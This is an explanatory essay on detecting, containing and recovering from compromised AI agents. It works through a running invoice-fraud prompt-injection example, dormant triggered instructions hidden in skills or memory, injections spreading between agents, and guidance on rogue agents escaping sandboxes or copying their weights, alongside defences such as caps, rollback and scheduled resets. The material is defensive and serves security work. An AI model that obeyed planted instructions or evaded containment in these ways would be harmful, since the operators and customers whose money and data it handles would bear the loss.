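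Even a sandbox without flaws has to let some things through. If a coding agent may post comments on an approved website, an attacker can have it post secrets there. A powerful credential works as well inside a sandbox as outside it. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes this problem in a Microsoft agent that looks after cloud services. Having people review its actions made it safer but limited what it could do alone, while permanent credentials had the opposite effect. Microsoft compromised by moving control from the model to the software around it.

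Spending caps limit the damage from a compromise that nobody has noticed:

largest loss = daily cap × number of calendar days in the exposure window

The invoice-paying agent's exposure window runs from Monday to Friday, so with a cap of £2,000 a day it could lose at most £10,000. The cap has to apply to each day's total, because an attacker can split a large payment into small ones. It should also cover all of an operator's agents together if one attack could reach several of them. A spending cap does not limit data leaks, and a single email can expose an entire customer list.

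An operator can also delay actions that are hard to reverse. Suppose every first payment to a new account waits 72 hours. If the agent requests the fraudulent payment on Wednesday, the money would leave on Saturday, and the accountant can cancel it on Friday if the accountant's checks include pending payments. A 24-hour delay would be too short, because the money would leave on Thursday. A delay is a proactive measure, but unlike a cap, it prevents harm only if someone notices the problem in time. It also makes honest suppliers wait, which is a good reason to reserve it for unusual or irreversible actions.

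### Containment after an alarm

Once an alarm sounds, an operator can revoke the agent's credentials, halt its run or disconnect its machine. Each of these leaves something that may continue:

| Action | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke credentials | New logins by the agent or by anyone who copied its keys | Sessions that are already open, on services that do not recheck the key |
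| Halt the run | Further decisions by the model | Programs it started, jobs it scheduled and other agents to which it gave work |
| Disconnect the machine | Network access for everything running on it | Use of stolen keys from other machines |

An operator may therefore need all three, and each requires preparation. Suppose the invoice-paying agent shares a key with the payroll software. Revoking the key would stop the fraud but also prevent the company from paying its staff, and an operator who isn't sure what else uses the key may hesitate for days. Giving every agent its own key avoids this problem.

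Hesitation to revoke exposed credentials seems to be common. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding them, reported that 64% of the valid credentials it discovered in 2022 still worked in January 2026. The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don't Know What Will Break* (2026) attributes slow revocation to uncertainty about what will break, though some owners may not have known about the exposure or cared. Automatic expiry would limit how long exposed credentials keep working.

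Saul (2026), who runs the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with security incidents, recommends that operators prepare by listing every key, account and delegated permission a system uses, mapping where its data goes, and recording how it tends to fail. They should also draw up a decision tree for containment that shows what they can isolate without stopping the business, and the consequences of doing nothing. According to Saul, teams that respond well differ from others in having done this work in advance, not in their speed.

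Someone also needs authority to act during an incident. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA dated 30 November 2026, advises organisations to name people who may carry out preapproved and tested containment actions. It also recommends rehearsing the response and practising how to preserve evidence, such as disk images and memory contents. The alert is about attackers who use AI agents to break into ordinary networks, but its advice probably also applies to agents that attackers have compromised, because either kind of agent can do a lot of damage while a manager waits for permission to disconnect a server.

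Automatic containment would be faster still, but false alarms make it disruptive. With the ten thousand false alarms a day in the earlier example, a system that revoked credentials after every alarm would rarely run. An operator could instead match the response to the strength of the evidence, such as by holding a single tool call after a weak alarm and revoking all the agent's keys only after a strong one.

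Halting an agent halfway through a task can cause harm. If the invoice-paying agent has sent a legitimate payment but not yet recorded it, its replacement may pay the same invoice again. The harness can reduce this risk if it is set up before the emergency to give each payment a unique reference that the bank will accept only once.

### What an operator can undo

Containment prevents further harm, but what remains of the earlier harm depends on what the agent did:

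| Action | What the operator can do afterwards | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Edited file | Restore an earlier version | Any decisions people made using the false version |
| Sent email | Recall it in some internal systems, or send a correction | The recipient's knowledge of what it said |
| Payment | Cancel it while it is pending, or ask for a refund | The loss, if the recipient refuses or has disappeared |
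| Leaked password | Change the password | Whatever the attacker did or copied before the change |
| Leaked medical record | Warn the patient and ask others to delete their copies | The disclosure |

Preparation can greatly reduce the trouble an action causes. For example, an edit to a file can be reversed only if someone kept an earlier version where the agent could not delete it. Delay also makes recovery harder, because colleagues may build on a false figure in a spreadsheet, and restoring the spreadsheet will not correct their work.

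Shishir Patil and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed GoEx in 2024. It bases the amount of freedom an agent gets partly on whether the agent's actions can be reversed. Its premise is that users often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the code that will produce it, so GoEx lets the agent act first and has the user validate the result afterwards. It uses undo and damage confinement to make this reasonably safe.

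GoEx undoes actions using whatever the affected system offers. Databases can usually group changes into a transaction and cancel the whole group, and version-control software can restore files. For an online service, GoEx pairs an action with a reverse action, such as deleting a message the agent has just posted. When an action has no dependable reverse, GoEx uses damage confinement. The user limits in advance which services and permissions the agent may use, so that the worst outcome is acceptable to the user.

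Undoing an action does not always undo its effects. For example, deleting a posted message does not make people forget it. Validating an action afterwards also depends on the user recognising a bad result. A user reviewing the invoice-paying agent's work would see a payment for the right amount in the right supplier's name, and might well approve it. GoEx is therefore better suited to visible mistakes than to attacks designed to look like normal business.

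Later systems extended undo from single actions to longer jobs. SagaLLM, which Edward Chang and Longling Geng described in 2025, borrows the saga method from databases. Each step in a plan has a compensating step, and if the plan fails, the system runs the compensating steps for the work done so far. If an agent booked a flight and a hotel but could not get a visa appointment, it would cancel the hotel and then the flight. Compensation may not restore the original state exactly, since the airline may keep a cancellation fee.

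STRATUS, also from 2025, applies rollback to agents that repair cloud services. It checks whether an attempted repair has made the service worse and, if so, undoes it before trying another. This lets an agent experiment, provided that the undo operations work. The check must also measure the right thing, since a service can pass every health check while an attacker is copying its data.

### AIR's response to an incident

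*AIR* (Agent Incident Response) adds incident detection and the prevention of repeat incidents to this kind of repair. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) describe it as the first incident-response framework for language-model agents. Developers write rules that name the tool whose use triggers the rule and state, in ordinary English, a condition to check and the steps to take if the condition holds.

In one example, a user asks a coding agent to tidy a project folder and report on the computer's configuration. The agent copies the system's list of user accounts into an unprotected temporary folder. AIR then handles the incident in four stages:

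1. **Detection.** The agent has just used its Python tool, which triggers a rule about sensitive files. The agent inspects the folder and its recent actions and decides that the condition holds, because a sensitive file is now in an unprotected place.
2. **Containment.** Following the rule, the agent deletes the copied file.
3. **Recovery.** The agent checks that no other sensitive files remain exposed. AIR then ends the original task.
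4. **Prevention of repeats.** The agent writes a new rule that blocks plans to copy files from system directories into users' folders. From then on, AIR checks each plan against this rule before the agent acts.

The original rule is reactive, while the new one works like a patch, proactively guarding against repeats. The new rule could also block an administrator's legitimate request to copy a system file.

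Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on coding agents, agents controlling a simulated household robot, and agents using a web browser. All ran on GPT-5. The researchers counted only tasks in which the agent actually caused an incident, and judged the outcomes by hand. The table adds up their results across categories of risk:

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Repeat prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
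| Coding | 567 | 542 (96%) | 122 of 122 judged repairable | 535 (94%) |
| Household robot | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 138 (97%) |
| Browser | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 43 (91%) |

The perfect repair score for coding agents covers only 22% of their incidents. Xiao and colleagues classed the other 445 as irreversible. That label is clearly right for posting sensitive files online, but it seems too strict for some other categories, such as writing a faulty search pattern, which a programmer could normally correct.

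The experiments support preparing a response in advance. When Xiao and colleagues removed the written repair steps and left the agent to work out its own, successful repairs fell from 92% to 81% for the household robot and from 98% to 77% for the browser agent. The response also took about 30% longer. But preparation can also go wrong. When GPT-5 rather than human developers wrote the rules, some required the agent to restore a deleted file, which was not feasible.

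To test prevention, the researchers ran the same sample of tasks three times and kept the new rules between rounds. Incidents fell from 54 to 6 to 0 for the coding agent, from 67 to 5 to 2 for the robot, and from 8 to 1 to 0 for the browser agent. These results show that AIR can stop an agent from repeating its mistakes, but they are weaker evidence of how well it prevents new attacks. The researchers also did not measure how much legitimate work the new rules blocked.

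AIR raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, but with a sample of that size, the true false alarm rate could still be about 3.5%. Each false alarm would end a legitimate task and might delete a file the user wanted. The checks also made safe tasks take 40% to 44% longer. On tasks with an incident, the check took 7 to 12 seconds on average, and containment and recovery took another 11 to 26 seconds.

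A more basic weakness is that the suspected agent judges its own actions and carries out the repair. That may be acceptable for accidental errors, and Xiao and colleagues suggest sending doubtful cases to a person or a second checker. But an injection that has made an agent copy a file might also make it classify the file as harmless. A harness could revoke the agent's access without the agent's cooperation.

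### Why replacing the model may not end a compromise

In the invoice example, replacing the agent's model with a fresh copy would not fix the problem, because the model was never altered. The new copy would retrieve the false account number from memory and pay the attacker again.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, lists many places outside the model where a hostile instruction can persist, including memory, document stores, skills (reusable instructions for particular jobs), plugins, tool descriptions and configuration. The instruction may stay dormant until a later message activates it. In Matsuoka's hypothetical case, a company uses the same agent on laptops, test servers and cloud systems. A popular skill contains a hidden rule to delete every reachable file and backup when certain topics appear together, and months later an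 ordinary-looking email mentions those topics. Deleting the email or replacing the model would leave the rule in place.

As of 5 August 2026, Matsuoka had found no public record of an attack that combined all these steps. Researchers have demonstrated the steps separately, often with high success rates, but the combination may not work as well. Recovery can fail even without such an elaborate attack, because a single poisoned record that survives the clean-up is enough to restart an ordinary fraud.

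Restoring a full backup can fail in the same way. An operator who makes backups every night and knows only about Wednesday's payment might restore Tuesday night's backup, which already contains the account number planted on Monday. Sunday's backup would be clean, but restoring it would also discard every legitimate record the agent had stored since.

A safer approach is to rebuild each part from a source that the compromised agent could not have changed:

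| Part | How it can bring the compromise back | What to rebuild it from |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and document stores | The agent retrieves a planted record | A backup from before the compromise, or trusted originals such as signed supplier contracts |
| Stored summaries | A summary repeats a false claim without saying where it came from | The user's own authenticated messages |
| Skills and tools | Hostile code or instructions load again in each session | A reviewed version whose fingerprint matches the original |
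| Configuration | An altered file restores the attacker's permissions or instructions | A copy that the agent can read but not edit |
| Model | Training or tampering has hidden a harmful behaviour in it | A verified copy of a version that the operator still trusts |
| Credentials | The attacker still holds the old keys | New keys, issued after the operator has revoked the old ones |

Summaries are easy to overlook because they look like the agent's own notes. If the harness wrote one after the agent read the hostile email, deleting the email and the planted record would leave the false account number in the summary. If the system tags each value with its sources, as CaMeL does while a plan runs, and keeps those tags in storage, the operator can find everything derived from the hostile email and delete only that. Without these tags, it may be safer to discard everything written since the earliest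 date the compromise could have happened.

The order of the work also matters, because new keys are no use if the agent is still running and can pass them to the attacker, and a rebuilt agent may be reinfected from a shared memory or another agent. Matsuoka shows with a worked example that such spread can sustain itself even when it looks weak within each group of agents. Suppose each infected office agent infects on average 0.5 other office agents and 0.6 coding agents, and each infected coding agent infects 0.5 other coding agents and 0.6 office agents. Neither group could keep the infection going alone, because each infected agent would cause fewer than one new infection within its own group. Across both groups, each infected agent causes 1.1 new infections, so the infection grows.

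When the groups differ, the equivalent of 1.1 is the spectral radius of the table of infection rates. The infection tends to grow if this number is above one and to die out if it is below. In Matsuoka's example it was 1.092, and controls on outside connections and on what agents could store reduced it to 0.381. The infection rates are assumptions, not measurements, but the example illustrates why an operator with many connected agents should separate them before starting to rebuild, or at least keep each rebuilt agent away from those that might still be infected.

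### How well agents investigate a break-in

A clean rebuild requires the operator to know what the attacker changed. Agents could help find those changes, and in *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well they do this on ordinary computers after an attack. They broke into ten cloud machines using real vulnerabilities and saved a copy of each machine's disk. They gave the copies to 23 language models, along with the alerts and scan results from a security product. Each model had to reconstruct the attack and write a plan for repairing the machine.

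On one machine, for example, the attacker guessed a password, installed software that mines cryptocurrency, and added a scheduled job, a startup script and a system service. These last three are persistence mechanisms, which let an attacker keep or regain control after a restart or a partial clean-up. If a responder deletes only the mining software, these mechanisms may reinstall it.

Security experts divided the work into 280 points to check, and three language models graded the answers. On average, the agents identified 75.4% of the direct evidence of a break-in, which the benchmark calls "intrusion entities", but only 58.8% of persistence mechanisms. They were generally good at following up alerts and much weaker at searching the disk for things that had not raised an alert. This is a serious problem for recovery because a missed persistence mechanism can undo the rest of the repair.

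Every model scored lower on planning the repair than on detecting the problems, and GPT-5.5 scored 34.7 percentage points lower. Planning scores averaged 55.3% for insecure settings, the best category, and 31.8% for the quality of the investigation and response. The agents tended to suggest the obvious first fix and omit the rest. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 72.4% across detection and planning, and no model found and planned to fix every problem on even one machine.

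Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores probably understate what agents can now do. The test also involved only ten machines, and none of them ran a compromised AI agent. An investigator of such an agent would have to search memories, summaries and skills as well as the disk, and a hostile instruction there may look just like ordinary text. An operator who rebuilds everything from known clean copies does not need to find every trace of the attack, so a full rebuild is attractive when the investigation is unreliable. The operator still has to find and close the original way in.

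### The US practices for rogue agents

The October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA apply many of these ideas to agents that exceed their authority when no attacker is involved. The practices are voluntary. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but may also help companies that deploy these agents. The document calls advanced AI "super intelligence", the term Johnson says the US government now prefers.

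The practices concern "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's rules or security measures. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox to finish a test would count. NIST, NSA and CISA exclude actions that an adversary instructed through prompt injection or a planted backdoor, so the invoice-paying agent in the example would not count. The document also covers near-misses, which may reveal a weak control before it leads to harm.

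There are ten practices, in five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls, and get staff and the organisation ready to respond |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity, and test and protect the monitors |
| Respond | Collect and analyse evidence, and limit or shut down the activity |
| Recover | Check and strengthen containment before agents resume work |
| Report | Coordinate with those affected, notify the government and share information publicly |

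Much of the preparation involves keeping an agent from gaining a foothold outside its task. Operators should restrict communication between agents to intended channels and look for ways an agent could persist or communicate without permission. They should pay particular attention to ways an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored, because an agent with a working copy of itself elsewhere would survive the shutdown of its original machine.

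The document also asks operators to decide in advance how they will respond to particular scenarios and to build software that can enforce those decisions automatically. They should agree on how to score the severity of an incident, run drills, and give outsiders a way to report incidents. Outside reports matter because an organisation attacked by an escaped agent may notice before the agent's operator does.

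Johnson reports that the guidance advises against relying solely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain the models under test. The leading companies would have to change their practice to follow this advice. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that these companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI for such monitoring because there was too much data for people to read. The guidance also recommends independent auditors, and that executives, once they know the risks, be more personally involved in deciding whether to pause or restart a project. An executive is better placed than an engineer to accept the consequences of a long pause, but also has more commercial reasons to end it early.

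## The lag between compromise and detection

An operator can respond to a compromise by revoking keys, halting runs and rebuilding memory, but only once somebody knows about it. In the invoice example, the compromise went undetected for four days, and the response then took an hour. An operator can try to shorten that lag, make attacks take longer, or remove attackers on a schedule, whether or not it has detected any.

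### Measuring security in time

Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, proposed that defenders measure security in units of time. In an article for Times Higher Education, he complained that companies keep building higher walls without any way to measure how strong the walls are. They can, however, measure how quickly they detect and stop an intruder. By his rule, a system is secure if

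P > D + R

where P is how long the protection holds, D is the time it takes to detect the attack, and R is the time it takes to respond. D + R is the exposure window.

Schwartau illustrates the rule with a jewellery shop. The alarm detects a break-in after one second, and the police arrive two minutes later. If the window offers no protection, the robbers have 121 seconds to work. Glass that took three minutes to break would make the shop secure by this rule, because the police would arrive before the robbers got in.

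By this rule, the 72-hour payment hold described earlier is long enough for the invoice example, because it makes P about five days, while D + R is four days and one hour.

Fast detection does not help if nobody is ready to respond. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, describe a co-pilot who hijacked an airliner in February 2014 and told ground control what he had done. The plane landed in Geneva at 6:02 am on a Monday without an escort from the Swiss Air Force, which did not operate before 8 am. Companies that run agents overnight can have the same gap. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, warn about systems that automatically approve a request if no reviewer answers in time. If the limit is two hours, an attacker can submit a dangerous request on Friday evening and have it carried out before anyone reviews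 it on Monday. Refusing unanswered requests would prevent this.

Schwartau's rule is hard to apply because P is often unknown. An operator can choose how long to hold a payment, but not how long a model will resist prompt injection, which may succeed on the first attempt. Farhang and Grossklags looked for real values of P in a public database of 5,856 security breaches. Only five of the malware and hacking cases gave an exact time between the compromise and the theft of data, and these times ranged from two days to two months. Four of the five also gave an exact time of discovery, and in all four the theft came before the discovery. This is weak evidence about attacks in general, because a database of breaches mostly leaves out attacks that defenders stopped in time.

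### How much agents can do before anyone notices

Agents can work much faster than people, so a short exposure window can contain a lot of activity. Suppose an attacker compromises 20 agents that each take two actions a second, and the operator needs 15 minutes to detect and stop them:

20 agents × 2 actions per second × 900 seconds = 36,000 actions

A person who took one action every ten seconds would manage 90 in the same time. Many agents would take fewer than 36,000, because the model needs time to choose each action. Most of the actions might be harmless, but the operator would still have to find out which ones were not.

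Detecting and stopping the agents in five minutes would reduce the total to 12,000. The operator can also limit how fast agents take consequential actions, which works without detection. If the harness limits each agent to ten outgoing emails in any hour, the 20 agents can send no more than 200 emails in those 15 minutes.

The arithmetic changes if the compromise spreads, for example because one agent writes a hostile instruction into a memory that others read. Suppose it starts with one agent and the number of compromised agents doubles every ten minutes. After t minutes the number is

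2^(t/10)

The table assumes that each agent takes two actions a second and that the doubling happens at the end of each ten minutes.

| Time since the first compromise | Compromised agents | Actions taken so far |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 8 | 8,400 |
| 1 hour | 64 | 75,600 |
| 1 hour 30 minutes | 512 | 613,200 |
| 2 hours | 4,096 | 4,914,000 |

Early detection helps much more against an attack that spreads. If the number of compromised agents is fixed, halving the exposure window halves the number of actions they take. In this example, where the attack spreads, stopping it after one hour instead of two prevents more than 98% of the actions.

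At this rate, an attack on a small company with 20 agents would run out of new ones to compromise within 50 minutes. Doubling every ten minutes is also a strong assumption. In Matsuoka's example of spread between office and coding agents, the number of new infections grows by 9.2% in each generation, so it doubles about every eight generations, or about every eight days if an infected agent takes a day to infect the next.

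Slow spread may be harder to notice, however. Matsuoka points out that agents that can only draft text may still pass a hostile instruction to agents that hold cloud or messaging credentials. The first infected agents might therefore do nothing visibly wrong, and the first sign of trouble might come from an agent with those credentials several steps later. Security guidance does not yet cover this kind of spread well. Nguyen and colleagues compared 16 security frameworks with a list of 193 threats to teams of agents, and found few established countermeasures for self-replicating prompts or poisoned shared memory. They drew up the list partly with generative AI, and it does not measure how often such attacks happen.

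### Dwell times in ordinary intrusions

Dwell time is how long an intruder goes unnoticed. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days for the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025, up from 11 days the previous year. For espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, the median was 122 days.

Mandiant attributes the rise to handling more cases in which attackers stayed hidden for a long time, often in network devices that ordinary monitoring does not cover. A typical company has therefore not necessarily become slower at detection. Organisations also found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024.

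Older figures look much worse but are hard to compare. Farhang and Grossklags found a mean discovery time of 198 days among 150 breaches up to 2016. A few very long cases can pull up a mean, and about 72% of the breaches were discovered in less than 198 days. The longest took six years, though Farhang and Grossklags suspect an error in the record.

All these figures leave out intrusions that nobody has found. An attacker who broke in during 2025 and is still hidden isn't counted in that year's median, so the typical lag is probably longer than 14 days.

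There are other reasons not to apply Mandiant's 14-day median to agents. Mandiant's cases were mostly conventional break-ins, and Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year when breaches resulted directly from AI. An attacker in a company network usually has to install software or log in from somewhere unusual, and either can reveal the attack. An agent that follows a planted instruction uses its own credentials and normal tools, so detection could take longer. It could also be faster, because a harness can log every tool call and a user may be watching the results. The lags investigators measured in July 2026, in the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, are more direct evidence than Mandiant's median, but they come from one incident.

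Even if the 14-day median carried over to agents, one agent taking two actions a second would take about 2.4 million actions in that time. Human attackers are also speeding up by preparing their tools in advance. Kutscher reports that the median time between one group breaking into a network and a second group taking over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

### Dormant compromise

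An attack on an agent can begin long before the agent does anything wrong. As well as false records, an attacker can plant an instruction that applies only under certain conditions. Matsuoka describes this as a rule with a trigger, T:

if T = 0, the agent behaves normally; if T = 1, it does what the attacker wants

The trigger may be a phrase, a combination of topics, a date, a particular tool, or something that builds up over several turns of a conversation. The person who activates the rule may not be the person who planted it. A second attacker might discover the trigger months later, or an ordinary email might contain it by chance.

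With a dormant compromise, the detection lag has two parts:

detection lag = time dormant + time from activation to detection

Suppose an attacker plants a rule on 1 March, an email triggers it on 1 June, and the operator notices on 3 June. The lag was 94 days, though the operator may think detection took two. If the company keeps its logs for 90 days, it will already have deleted the record of how the attacker planted the rule, and if it keeps nightly backups for a month, every backup will contain the rule.

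The dates in this example are invented, but ordinary security has the same problem with logs. Kutscher reports that BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that attackers install on network devices, has gone unnoticed for nearly 400 days. Companies that delete their logs after 90 days cannot find out how it got in or reconstruct everything the attackers did. Kutscher recommends keeping logs for much longer and storing them centrally. This gives the operator a chance to work out when the compromise began, though it does not shorten the lag.

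Testing is unlikely to find a well-chosen trigger. If the trigger is a pair of terms, a vocabulary of 10,000 gives about 50 million possible pairs, and trying one per second would take about 19 months. Testing the model in a chat window could also miss a trigger that depends on a tool or on stored memory. Matsuoka argues that tests have to cover the whole agent system, because a model that passes in one harness may behave differently in another.

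Monitoring the agent's actions does not help during the dormant period either, because those actions are normal. The operator might do better to check each new memory entry and its source before it is saved. For example, a rule could allow only trusted sources to supply account numbers.

After activation, an attacker can delay detection further by changing the agent's behaviour gradually, as in the slow attack that Helm and colleagues simulated.

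### Renewing secrets on a schedule

If some compromises will go unnoticed for months, an operator may want defences that remove attackers without having to find them. Cryptographers call this proactive security. The idea goes back to *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, a 1991 paper by Rafail Ostrovsky and Moti Yung about an attacker who moves between the computers in a network. The attacker never controls too many at once, but over time may control every one. If each computer holds a fixed part of a secret, the attacker can eventually collect all the parts. The defence is to keep changing the parts, so that old ones become useless.

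For example, two servers can share the secret number 42 by holding two numbers that add up to it. On Monday the first server holds 10 and the second holds 32. Overnight they agree on a random number, 7, which the first adds to its number and the second subtracts from its own. On Tuesday they hold 17 and 25, which still add up to 42. An attacker who steals 10 from the first server on Monday and 25 from the second on Tuesday gets 35 instead of 42. Real schemes use much larger random numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one server's number alone reveals nothing about the secret.

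The servers renew their numbers every night whether or not anyone suspects an attack, so the protection does not depend on detection. It also requires each server to delete its old number and have a way to remove the attacker. An attacker who controls both servers on the same night still gets the secret.

An operator could protect a key that signs payments by splitting it between two machines that the agent cannot read, and renewing the shares. An attacker could then no longer steal the key by taking over one machine. However, if the agent is allowed to ask the machines to sign payments, a compromised agent can ask them to sign a fraudulent one without stealing the key. The operator also needs rules about payments to prevent this misuse.

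Some cryptographic systems replace the whole key at regular intervals, called epochs. In forward-secure systems, a thief who steals the current key cannot work out the keys of past epochs, so older messages stay private. But the thief may be able to work out later keys. Systems that protect both past and future epochs need a second party to help with each key change.

Credentials that expire are a simpler version of the same idea. If a token lasts one hour and a thief copies it at a random moment, the copy will work for half an hour on average and never for more than an hour. A token that never expires works until somebody revokes it. Kutscher reports that attackers collect long-lived tokens from software suppliers and use them to steal data from the suppliers' customers.

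An hour is a long time for an access token to remain valid, because an agent taking two actions a second could take 7,200 before the token expires. Expiry also does little if the attacker still controls the agent, because the agent will receive a new token when the old one expires. It works best against an attacker who has copied the token but no longer has access to the agent. To remove an attacker who is still influencing the agent, the operator also has to reset the agent.

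### FlipIt

Frequent resets cost money and interrupt work, so an operator needs to decide how often to reset. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) studies this choice as a game between an attacker and a defender competing for control of the same resource, such as a password or a computer. Either player can take control at any time by making a move, which has a cost. Neither can see the other's moves, so a player finds out who was in control only by moving, and the move is wasted if that player already had control.

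For an agent, the defender's move might be to rebuild the agent from a clean copy with new keys, and the attacker's move might be a new prompt injection. Each player's score is

benefit = share of time in control − (cost of a move × moves per day)

with the cost measured in days of control. If an attack costs $100 and controlling the agent earns the attacker $50 a day, the attacker's cost is two days.

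In the simplest version, both players move at regular intervals and neither knows the other's timing. If the defender moves at least as often as the attacker,

attacker's share of time = attacker's rate / (2 × defender's rate)

Suppose the operator resets the agent every day and the attacker attacks every two days. Each day between resets then has a one-in-two chance of containing an attack. The attack is equally likely to come at any moment, so on a day with an attack, the attacker controls the agent for half of the day on average. Overall, the attacker controls the agent for 0.5 / 2 = 25% of the time.

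If the defender moves less often than the attacker, the same formula with their roles swapped gives the defender's share. The table shows the results for an attack every two days.

| Time between resets | Attacker's share of time |
|---|---|
| 12 hours | 12.5% |
| 1 day | 25% |
| 2 days | 50% |
| 7 days | 86% |
| 30 days | 97% |

Monthly resets therefore achieve very little against this attacker. Even daily resets leave the attacker in control for an average of six hours a day, long enough for an agent to take 43,200 actions at two per second. But this protection doesn't depend on the operator detecting attacks.

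#### Making attacks unprofitable

Frequent resets can also deter attackers. If an attack costs $100 and earns $50 a day, the attacker needs two days of control to break even. If the operator resets the agent every three days, an attack at a random time gives at most a day and a half of control on average, worth $75. The attacker therefore loses money on average and does better to stop. In general, regular resets deter an attacker who does not know their timing if the interval between them is less than twice the break-even time, which here means less than four days.

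The defender needs low-cost resets to keep this up. Van Dijk and colleagues find that in the regular game, the player with the higher cost per move gains nothing overall when both sides play as well as they can. If an attack costs one and a half times as much as a reset, the attacker still holds the resource a third of the time, but the attacks cost as much as that control is worth. Virtual machines help because an operator can restore a clean copy in a couple of minutes, while rebuilding a physical computer takes much longer.

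#### Attackers who learn the timing

These results depend on the attacker not knowing when the resets happen. If the operator resets the agent at midnight every day, an attacker who learns this can attack a minute later and keep control for almost the whole day. A random schedule makes the next reset impossible to predict, because a reset is equally likely at every moment, however long ago the last one was. The table compares the share of time the attacker has control under different schedules, all averaging one reset a day.

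| Schedule of resets | Attack every day | Attack every two days |
|---|---|---|
| Regular, with timing unknown to the attacker | 50% | 25% |
| Random | 63% | 43% |
| Regular, with timing known to the attacker | Nearly 100% | About 50% |

Random resets are worse than regular ones against an attacker who knows nothing, because some gaps between resets are long. But they are much better against one who attacks daily and knows the timing. The defender can combine the two approaches by waiting a fixed minimum time after each reset and then a random time. Van Dijk and colleagues found in experiments that this gives the defender a higher benefit than purely random resets.

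Randomizing reset times stops helping if the attacker can easily see each reset as it happens. For instance, an injected instruction could make an agent visit the attacker's website every hour. When the visits stop, the attacker knows to attack again. Restricting the agent's network access would make resets harder to observe.

Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, in *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, apply the game to email passwords. They assume that a password reset costs $17 in time and trouble and that the account is worth $2 a day to whoever controls it. A company that resets passwords every 90 days on a known schedule does badly, because an attacker can steal each new password straight away. With random resets, the best average interval depends on what a stolen password costs:

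| Attacker's cost per password | Best average time between resets | Attacker's best response |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | 289 days | Attack every 35 days |
| $18 | 66 days | Attack every 42 days |
| $20 | 10 days | Stop attacking |

When attacks are very cheap, the company seldom resets anything because competing would cost too much. Once attacks cost $20, the company does better to reset often enough to drive the attacker away. The dollar figures are only illustrative, but they show that a small change in the attacker's costs can greatly change the best reset schedule. Prompt injection may be very cheap, since the attacker only has to send some text. If so, an operator would do better to make successful attacks harder than to rely on resets alone.

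#### Combining renewal with detection

Bowers and colleagues also show how even poor detection can make scheduled renewal cheaper. In their example, a company has 10,000 keys, and an attacker can steal them all for $10,000. Each stolen key earns the attacker $4 a year, or $40,000 a year for all of them. The attacker needs three months to recover the cost, so replacing the keys slightly more often than every three months makes the theft unprofitable, even if it happens right after a replacement.

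Now suppose that each stolen key has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing the theft, and that a detected theft earns nothing. An attacker who steals every key has only a 37% chance of going unnoticed, so the expected earnings fall to about $14,700 a year. The attacker then needs 248 days to recover the cost, and the company can replace its keys proportionally less often. A detector that almost never notices an individual stolen key therefore cuts the yearly cost of renewal from $4 to $1.47 per key, a saving of nearly two-thirds.

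The game fits some attackers better than others. It assumes that the attacker wants to keep control and will stop if attacks cost more than they earn. An intelligence agency may not care about the cost. An attacker who wants one fraudulent payment needs control for only a few seconds, so a daily reset will usually come too late. Caps and delays on payments protect better against that attacker.

### When a reset does not remove everything

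FlipIt also assumes that every reset works, so the 25% figure is correct only if the daily reset removes the attacker completely. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest a more realistic version in which the defender can either patch a computer or reinstall its software. Patching takes fewer resources but does not remove an attacker who used a previously unknown flaw.

Occasional reset failures matter little if they are independent. In the example with daily resets and an attack every two days, suppose each reset has a 10% chance of failing. If one fails, the next day's will probably succeed, so the attacker's share of time rises only from 25% to about 30%.

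The result is very different if the reset always misses the same place. Suppose one attack in ten plants an instruction in memory that the reset doesn't clear. On average, the attacker will need ten attacks, or about 20 days, to plant one. After that, the attacker controls the agent continuously, even if it is reset every hour. The operator may also be less suspicious because they believe the agent was clean that morning.

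Attackers on ordinary networks already look for places where their access will survive a reset. Kutscher reports that the BRICKSTORM malware routinely survives reboots and standard clean-ups. Ransomware groups have created administrator accounts that still work after a company changes its passwords, and have deleted cloud backups so that the company cannot restore its systems. A dependable reset of an agent has to include its memory, skills and configuration as well as the model and its keys, as a rebuild after a known compromise does.

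A complete reset also erases whatever the agent has legitimately learned. An operator could reduce this loss by keeping useful records in a store that the agent can read but only a separate, trusted process can change. Those records would survive the reset, and an attacker who had compromised the agent could not alter them directly. However, if the trusted process accepts a false record, that record will survive too.

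A reset also leaves the original weakness open, so if an email fooled the agent, a similar one can fool the clean copy. Patches may not arrive in time either, since Kutscher estimates that attackers now exploit software flaws an average of seven days before a patch is available. Scheduled resets can therefore limit how long each compromise lasts, but reducing how often compromises happen requires changing the system.

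### Reporting deadlines

Several laws require companies to report security incidents quickly, but most of the deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the incident, so they may do little to encourage faster detection.

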